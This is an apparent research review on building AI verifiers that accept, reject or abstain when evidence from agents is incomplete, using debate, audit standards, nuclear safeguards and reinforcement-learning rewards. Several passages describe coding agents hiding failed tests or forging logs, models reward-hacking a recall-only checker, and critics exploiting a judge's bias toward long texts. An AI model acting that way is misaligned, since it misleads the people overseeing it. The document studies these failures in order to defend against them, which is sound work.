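On GPQA Diamond, accepted answers were more accurate than those not accepted for every pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than the ones it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it knew something about and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A verifier that finds nothing to question may not understand the subject. Developers can detect this by testing each pair on questions from the same field with known answers. The field matters because the same two models did well on GPQA Diamond and badly on Humanity's Last Exam.

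Deliberation is not clearly better than simpler methods. When Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This was more accurate than both Sonnet rows in the table and covered more questions than the stricter one, but it took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic procedure and six for the stricter one. The two methods make partly different errors. On the 54% of questions where both methods rated the answer reliable, it was right 96.3% of the time.

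Prover-Verifier Deliberation also assumes that the prover defends the answer it considers best. A source that wants a wrong verdict would prepare claims that survive questioning. In two tests reported in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the verifier rejected most attempts by a prover instructed to defend a wrong answer, but these results don't establish a limit on the error rate. When the source is untrusted, a challenge should end in a check that the verifier can run itself.

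### Turning claims into checks that can run

Sun and colleagues designed Agent-as-a-Verifier so that the source doesn't define success. One language model writes the list of requirements from the original task and the state of the files before the work began, without access to the agent's report or results. The agent therefore can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". A second model checks the list by searching for a faulty result that would meet every requirement and a good result that would fail one.

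Other models then propose a check for each requirement, run it on the delivered files and review whether the result settles the question. An ordinary program combines the outcomes into a verdict, so no language model can declare a pass on its own. The certificate lists every required check with its evidence, including checks that did not finish or could not run. A reader can see what remains unresolved and repeat the checks that ran.

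In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to find the dominant eigenvector of a matrix. The benchmark, which tested correctness on only one fixed matrix of each size, gave the program full marks. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices, found one for which the program gave a wrong result, and saved it as a counterexample.

The system still depends on the judgment of the models that write and review the checks. In two of the six tasks where it failed to rank a good attempt first, it approved a faulty attempt because the checks relied on files that the agent had produced. In another two, it rejected the only good attempt because it read one sentence of the task too literally. In the last two, the decisive check could not run.

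Sun and colleagues also let a working agent submit claims to the verifier and receive counterexamples before finishing. The agent then completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each run took about ten times as long, so this verification makes most sense when a false acceptance would have serious consequences.

### Adding an opposing source

The verifier can also use a second source that gains by exposing the first one's errors. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions.

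In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the models could read a text that the judge could not see, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Zachary Kenton's team found smaller benefits that year on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from an opponent revealing evidence that the first model left out, so debate may help a verifier with partial evidence, provided that the opponent can see the rest.

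The newest results with human judges also favor debate over a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Even after a debate, people were not much better than chance at choosing between two answers.

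When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Adding more models to a group of judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps a model. In their version, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. The judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony, much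 as the judges that Brown and colleagues tested deferred to a supposed expert. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

An opponent can also exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems and criticize solutions. At first, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. With critiques limited to 150 words or fewer, the judge stayed accurate much longer than when it saw only the solutions.

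A weak judge may do better when two models cooperate than when they argue against each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models that disagree try to resolve the disagreement together. The cooperative procedure did better in 10 of 12 conditions, with the clearest advantage for weak judges, while debate was more effective with stronger ones. Cooperation is riskier if both models gain from the same wrong verdict.

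In the coding example, the verifier could give a second agent all 40 committed records and reward it for every real contradiction it finds. If only one record contradicts the claim, the second agent can point to it, and the verifier only has to check that record instead of drawing 38. The verifier repeats the run itself, so it doesn't need to trust the second agent. But the second agent may report nothing because it missed a contradiction or has its own reason to stay silent, so the verifier should still draw some records at random.

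## What auditors do when evidence is incomplete

Financial auditors have long faced a version of the verifier's problem. A company prepares its own accounts, holds most of the evidence for them and usually gains from a favorable opinion. The auditor must judge whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national versions of them. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standards.

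### Enough evidence, and of the right kind

*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500, Audit Evidence*, issued by the British regulator, the FRC, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence as the basis for an opinion. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and "appropriate" refers to its quality, which depends on its relevance and reliability.

Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), the amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk of misstatement and the quality of the evidence. A common model for the role of risk multiplies the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement by the chance that the auditor's procedures would miss it. If the target for this product is 5%, an auditor who sees a 50% chance of misstatement can accept a 10% chance of missing it. If the chance of misstatement is only 20%, the auditor can accept a 25% chance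 of missing it and needs less evidence.

A verifier should not copy this formula, because the product is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. Suppose half of all fixes are broken, the checks miss 10% of the broken ones, and working fixes always pass. Out of 100 fixes, 50 working and five broken ones pass, so 9% of accepted fixes are broken. To meet the 0.95 threshold from the coding example, the checks could miss only about 5% of broken fixes.

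Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. To find invented sales, an auditor starts with the recorded sales and looks for the shipping papers. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor starts with the shipping papers and looks for the sales records. A verifier can also check a coding agent's report in both directions, looking up each reported test in the test system's log to find invented runs and each logged run in the report to find omitted ones. If it did only the first check, it would find nothing wrong with an agent that reported three genuine passes and left out seven failures.

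As for reliability, the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside it. PakAccountants' *ISA 500* summarizes the fuller international ranking, which carries over fairly well to the coding agent:

| More reliable for an auditor | Less reliable | Equivalent for the coding verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent outside source | The company's own evidence | The test system's log, compared with the agent's report |
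| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence that arrives through someone else | The verifier's own test run, compared with pasted output |
| Records under effective controls | Records under weak controls | A log the agent can't edit, compared with one it can |
| Documents | Spoken statements | Saved output, compared with "all tests passed" |
| Originals | Copies | The full log file, compared with an excerpt |

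Auditors also sometimes receive outside evidence through the company, such as a bank statement it forwards as a PDF. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company received and processed it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. An untrusted source could likewise change test output before pasting it.

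### Management's word and blocked confirmations

Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded every transaction. ISA 580, the standard on these letters, treats the statements as necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own. The auditor must still gather as much other evidence as they would without the letter. If the managers refuse to sign the core statements, or the auditor has serious enough doubts about their integrity, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

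The letter is useful because it turns an omission into a false statement. A verifier can get the same benefit by requiring the coding agent to state that its report covers every test run, including failed ones. If the log then shows runs missing from the report, the agent has made a false claim that its developers can penalize. If the agent won't make the statement, the verifier has a reason to abstain.

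When an outsider, such as the company's bank, knows the answer, the auditor can ask it directly. ISA 505 governs these confirmations. The auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and receives the reply without going through the company. The auditor must also make sure the address is genuine, because a company that supplied a false one could write the reply itself. A verifier runs the same risk if it queries a test server at an address the agent provided.

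Sometimes management won't let the auditor send a request for evidence. The auditor must then ask why, look for evidence of whether the reason is valid, reassess the risk of misstatement and fraud, and try to get the evidence another way. If the refusal is unreasonable or no other procedure works, the auditor takes the matter to the people who oversee management, usually the board, and considers how this affects the audit opinion. A verifier could follow the same steps in the same order when an agent blocks access to a log, with the person responsible for the agent in place of the board.

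### Four opinions instead of two verdicts

Under ISA 705, what an auditor reports when there is a problem depends on whether the auditor has found a misstatement or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to specific parts of the accounts, affects a substantial share of them, or concerns something fundamental to understanding them.

| What the auditor finds | Opinion | Closest response from a verifier |
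|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no material misstatement | Unqualified | Accept |
| A material misstatement that is not pervasive | Qualified | Reject that part and accept the rest |
| Missing evidence whose possible effects are material but not pervasive | Qualified | Abstain on that part and accept the rest |
| A material and pervasive misstatement | Adverse | Reject |
| Missing evidence whose possible effects are material and pervasive | Disclaimer of opinion | Abstain |

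An auditor who gives a qualified opinion approves the accounts except for "the effects" of a known misstatement or "the possible effects" of missing evidence. Adverse and favorable opinions both require sufficient appropriate evidence, so an auditor who merely lacks evidence cannot declare the accounts false.

If management limits the audit, the auditor asks it to remove the limit, raises the matter with the board and looks for other evidence before giving any of these opinions. If the evidence is still missing and its possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

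In the coding example, seven missing results out of ten are a pervasive gap, so the verifier should abstain. If nine tests passed and the missing one covered only PDF export, it could accept the narrower claim that the fix works, except possibly for PDF export. But investors can allow for an exception when they read accounts, whereas merging a change puts all of it into the product. The verifier should approve the change only if the narrower claim is enough for the project. Otherwise, it should hold the change until the last result arrives.

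An accept-or-reject output loses most of this information. Suppose a verifier does not accept 40 fixes, ten because a test failed and 30 because results were missing, and half of those 30 work. If it can only answer "reject", it declares 15 working fixes broken. The coding agent may then rewrite working code instead of sending the missing results.

### How nuclear inspectors grade their conclusions

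The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, draws only the conclusions its access can support. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the agency verifies the declaration. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places to look for undeclared material.

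The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024. A table from the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, breaks down the conclusions:

| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| | 1 | None |
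| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| | 14 | None |
| Agreement covering specific items | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

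The agency drew its broadest conclusion only for states with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more access. Having a protocol did not guarantee that conclusion, because inspectors still had to do the work to justify it. For 61 states with a protocol, the agency found no sign of diversion but was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

The 15 states with no conclusion were not under suspicion. They have little or no nuclear material and are on an old form of agreement that suspends most inspections. The year before, the IAEA had drawn a conclusion for every state with a comprehensive agreement. It explains that it could no longer do so for these 15 because of the limits on what it can verify there and because its board had authorized new terms as long ago as 2005. Inspectors can decline to give a verdict on a state that is probably innocent. A verifier that lacks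 access to an agent's test log can also withhold a verdict without accusing the agent of anything.

Iran, which has a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, was among the 31 states for which the IAEA concluded that declared material remained in peaceful activities. In June 2025, when Iran had stockpiled more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA said it could not give assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve outstanding questions. Both statements could be correct because the first covered only declared material. Likewise, a verifier that has confirmed only that three test results are genuine should report only that.

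### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that a trustee in Asia held €1.9 billion for it in escrow accounts. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and given its 2018 accounts an unqualified opinion. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines told EY that the documents for the escrow accounts were fake. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

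That month, the Financial Times reported that EY, in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018, had not asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to confirm large sums the bank supposedly held for the company. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY described the case as an elaborate fraud involving parties in several countries.

The trustee could look like an independent outside source, which would put its evidence near the top of the auditors' ranking. But a trustee's letter shows only what the trustee claims the bank holds. The missing check was to ask the bank itself, using an address the auditor had found independently, and to have the bank reply directly to the auditor. No amount of further documents from the trustee could have replaced that check. A coding agent could create the same problem by having a second agent certify its test results. Before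 relying on that certificate, the verifier has to find out who chose the second agent and whether it saw the tests run.

Another accounting firm, KPMG, carried out a special investigation for Wirecard and reported in April 2020 that it had not obtained enough evidence to confirm the escrow balances. This was about two months before anyone could show that the balances were false. For US audits, a PCAOB standard on confirmations now addresses this kind of gap by requiring auditors to confirm cash with whoever holds it or to read the holder's records directly. It applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

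Wirecard was an extreme case, but auditors often give opinions without enough evidence. PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of audits each year and record those in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. The share fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% among the four largest US firms. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they are risky, so the rates do not describe all audits. The accounts were not necessarily wrong either, since an auditor can approve correct accounts without doing the work to know they are correct. A verifier can likewise reach a right verdict without enough evidence for it.

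### How outside evaluators of AI developers report their limits

Organizations that evaluate AI companies have begun to report what information they could not see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

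METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR could not say the same in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

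Readers of that assessment also have only partial evidence. They cannot check the redacted part and have to rely on METR's judgment, but they know which conclusions depend on it. Without the table, they might have assumed that all the evidence had been published.

METR's verdicts also go beyond agreeing or disagreeing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, but left open whether the conclusion was true. Among other problems, the section cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, resembles a qualified opinion. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had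 on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI offers narrower access. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each gets the access that its particular assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one set of terms in detail:

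- Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.
- OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

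Verifiers could adopt the first of these practices directly by listing their refused requests next to their verdicts, so that a reviewer can see whether missing evidence was unavailable or never requested.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which the lab calls "meta-transparency". Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An attestation is close to the letter that managers sign for an auditor. It makes the company answerable for the statement, but the company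 is still its source.

Critics doubt that this access is enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet the pledge, and researchers told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that it falls far short. Both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026).

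### Where the comparison with auditors breaks down

Auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but evaluators of AI risk have nothing similar. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A coding verifier is in a better position than these evaluators if the project has a clear specification and good tests.

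The law also gives auditors support that an AI verifier lacks. In Britain, auditors have a right to see a company's books at any time, and knowingly misleading them is a crime. Auditors can also be punished for their own failures. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. A fine does not deter an AI verifier, so its developers have to account for the harm of a false acceptance when they train it and set its thresholds.

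A verifier has some advantages over an auditor. It can often rerun a test in minutes, whereas an auditor cannot repeat a year of business to check the sales. The verifier's developer can give it read access to every log and block the merge until a missing result arrives. An auditor usually works to a deadline, for a client that pays the fee and may want to publish its accounts.

Trusting documents is the auditing habit least suited to an AI verifier. International standards let auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. This is workable when forgery is a crime and most companies don't attempt it. But a coding agent can produce a convincing fake log in seconds, so a verifier should not give the agent's documents the same trust.

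A company faces its auditor about once a year, whereas an agent in training may face the same verifier thousands of times and learn from each verdict. ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by visiting a warehouse without notice. This partly protects against clients that learn their auditors' habits. A verifier needs much more unpredictability, with fresh test inputs as well as random draws from past runs.

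## Training a verifier to accept, abstain and ask

A developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a verifier how serious each mistake is. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the responses that earned more reward more likely. A simple reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong verdict, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. A verdict that is correct with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule expressed as a reward. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets λ to 0, which encourages guessing. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 19 puts it at 0.95.

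A single penalty treats both kinds of error alike. With a penalty of 19 for each, the coding verifier would reject a fix only if it had less than a 5% chance of working, although the losses in that example justify rejecting below 25%. The verifier therefore needs two penalties. Subtracting each loss in the example (20, 4 or 0) from the loss of 1 for abstaining gives these rewards:

| Response | The fix works | The fix is broken |
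|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −19 |
| Reject | −3 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

These rewards give the same thresholds as the losses. With a penalty of λ₁ for false acceptance and λ₂ for false rejection, the verifier should accept if the probability that the fix works is above λ₁/(1 + λ₁) and reject if it is below 1/(1 + λ₂).

To train the verifier to make requests as well, the developer subtracts an amount from the final reward for each one. In the earlier example of a fix with an 80% chance of working and a strong test, if the deduction is 0.10, running the test and then choosing the best response earns 0.67 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining at once. Without a deduction, an extra request never lowers the expected reward, so training gives the verifier no reason to stop asking. It could even avoid every penalty by asking until it reaches the turn limit, if the developer scores that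 outcome as an abstention. A bonus for asking would be worse, because it would also reward useless requests.

The developer also has to know which claims in the training set are true. For code, the developer can run a full set of tests on each fix and show the verifier only some of the results. Errors in these labels matter because a model can learn to exploit them during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to write explanations under a checker that measured only recall, the share of the relevant items that an explanation cites. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.974 on the checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. Training with an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871. Before using a checker as a reward, a developer can have a person review its decisions on the model's own outputs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem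 Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such a review of 177 outputs, which traced no error to a faulty checker.

### Fixed penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call training with this three-part reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried telling models about the penalty without training them on it. Even with a stated penalty of 100, eleven leading models of the time typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

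They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles with a different penalty in each run. With no penalty, it answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. On competition mathematics, a larger model's error rate fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty of 10, while its abstention rate rose from almost zero to 34%.

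Repeating a question after the model abstains can undo what it learned in training. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and repeated each question when it abstained, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong or malformed answers also rose, from 3% to 7%. A pipeline that reruns a verifier until it gets a verdict would similarly weaken the threshold.

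*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL, another method of this kind, uses a fixed penalty of 1. A verifier trained that way should accept any fix that is more likely than not to work. If the consequences of a wrong decision change, the team has to train another verifier. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model with varying penalties and stating the current penalty in the prompt. Across the range of penalties, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

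### Rewards for honest probabilities

The developer can instead train the verifier to state a probability and let an ordinary program apply the thresholds. This works only if the reward makes an honest probability the best one to state. Suppose a verifier believes that a claim is true with probability q but states c. The Brier score penalizes it by the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The expected penalty is

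q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The verifier can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when c equals q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the verifier states what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If q is 0.8, stating 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, stating 1 has 0.20 and stating 0.5 has 0.25. Many natural rules lack this property. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, a verifier that believed 0.8 would do better to state 1, with an expected penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.32.

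RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), by Damani and colleagues, trains question-answering models with a Brier penalty added to the usual reward for a correct answer. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, that read a problem with two proposed solutions and rated each solution from 0 to 10. Training used a logarithmic score, which is proper like the Brier score but punishes confident errors more heavily.

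At first the verifier gave almost everything a high rating. Training fixed this, but when Garg and colleagues added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5. A verifier that can't tell good solutions from bad is right to rate them near the middle, so changing the penalty would not have helped. Instead, they let the verifier reason at greater length, removed the hardest problems and adjusted the training settings.

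Garg and colleagues' reward is poorly suited to a verifier that needs a threshold of 0.95. A logarithmic score can become infinitely negative, so they converted ratings of 0 to 10 into probabilities of 0.1 to 0.9. The verifier therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving a 10 to any solution with at least a 90% chance of being right, and the reward doesn't train it to distinguish 0.90 from 0.99. A developer who limits the score in this way should put the limits well beyond the thresholds.

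### Confidence targets in the prompt

He and colleagues trained a single model to follow a target, t, that the user states in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. In an earlier attempt, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, the model behaved almost identically whatever the target.

He and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains in six of eight responses and is wrong in the other two. If the penalty is 1, each wrong response is 0.75 below the average. If the penalty is 9, each is 6.75 below, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large.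 The result after division is −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty doesn't change the training signal.

Their method, RLEC, omits the division. It also scales down the rewards for high targets, because the penalty would otherwise grow without limit as the target approaches 1. The scaling gradually gets stronger during training, but it doesn't change the threshold. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

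The larger of the two models that He and colleagues trained met its targets almost exactly when they pooled all eight sets of test questions. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and RLCR did equally badly. Because a model may fail to meet a target given in its prompt, the developer still has to measure the error rate on the kind of claims the verifier will see.

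Neither method was better overall. On a score that counts both errors and missed answers, RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). RLCR's model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a program could not apply a threshold of 0.95. RLEC's model responded to changes of 0.01 in the target. On one set of mathematics problems it did so up to 0.95, although it was trained only on targets up to 0.90. RLCR's advantage for a verifier is that a program can also use the stated probabilities to calculate the value of a further test.

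### Why a high penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything

In theory, raising λ only makes the model drop its least certain answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that training can instead turn on the model's average accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, where it was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same on average if λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained for 100 steps with penalties on either side of this critical value:

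| Penalty | Multiple of the critical value | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems it should have abstained on.

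In the run at 1.25 times the critical value, answering was a losing choice at first, but the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past 0.75 within 40 steps, before it had given up. In the runs at four times the critical value, accuracy reached only 0.80 and 0.77 before the model stopped answering, which left it nothing to learn from. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving and giving up. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained nearly gave up too with a penalty of 10. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

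A verifier whose acceptances are right 80% of the time has a critical penalty of 4. If the developer starts training with the full penalty of 19, the verifier may learn never to accept. It is safer to start below 4 and raise the penalty as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where the model could earn a small, certain reward by claiming that a statement followed from some rules, or a larger one by proving that it did not. Models that were first rewarded only for valid proofs ended up answering honestly on 78% to 82% of the statements that did not follow, compared with 20% to 47% for models that skipped this stage. The schedule has not been tested for abstention.

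### When the reward can't check one of the verdicts

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to check Python programs, which is closer to the coding verifier's job. The model could call a program buggy and give an input on which it failed, or call it correct without proof. Tests can confirm a bug but can't show that there are none, so the model received a reward of 0.3 whenever it said "correct", even if the program had a bug. The same would happen with a real reward when its tests miss the bug. For an input that exposed a bug, the model received a reward of r, which could be higher or lower than 0.3.

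Before this training, 73.5% of the inputs that one model proposed for buggy programs did expose the bug. Trying to expose a bug therefore earned 0.735r on average, compared with a certain 0.3 for wrongly accepting the program. Bottman and Oblomkov varied r, with one 100-step run for each value:

| Average pay for trying to expose a bug, divided by pay for saying "correct" | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
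|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

When the reward for accepting was slightly larger, the model learned to accept everything. When the reward for exposing bugs was three times as large, the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy, although it could never be rewarded for doing so. It had applied what it learned on buggy programs to correct ones. In another run, the training set contained only buggy programs, and within 30 steps the model rejected every correct program.

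A verifier's training set needs plenty of true claims, and the developer should watch both error rates during training. If the tests used to label the claims miss many faults, some false claims will be labeled true, and training will reward the verifier for accepting them even if the developer meant to penalize false acceptances.

### Explaining what is missing

An abstention is more useful if the verifier says which evidence would settle the case. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. When a question was unanswerable, for example because it used an undefined variable, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. It received a penalty of 1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

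| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Trained on examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Examples, then the full reward | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| Same, with no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| Reward only, no examples | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

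Without written examples, the model learned to abstain through reinforcement learning but rarely explained why. Removing the bonus had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct explanations from 55.1% to 50.2%. Penalizing needless abstentions nearly halved them.

This reward does not set a confidence threshold, because it does not penalize a wrong answer to an answerable question. If a question is certain to have an answer, the model's best policy is always to guess. A verifier would also need the penalties for wrong verdicts.

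*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses models that detect a gap in the evidence but answer anyway. The model must first state whether the question is answerable, and part of its reward depends on whether its final response is consistent with that statement. Similarly, the coding verifier would list the missing results and then be rewarded only if its verdict is consistent with the list.

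### Learning when to stop asking

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained a model to gather evidence before deciding. Their 731 cases come from investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence and the titles of the rest. It can request up to 12 items per turn for up to 15 turns. It then closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. For most cases, the right decision is whatever the official investigation concluded.

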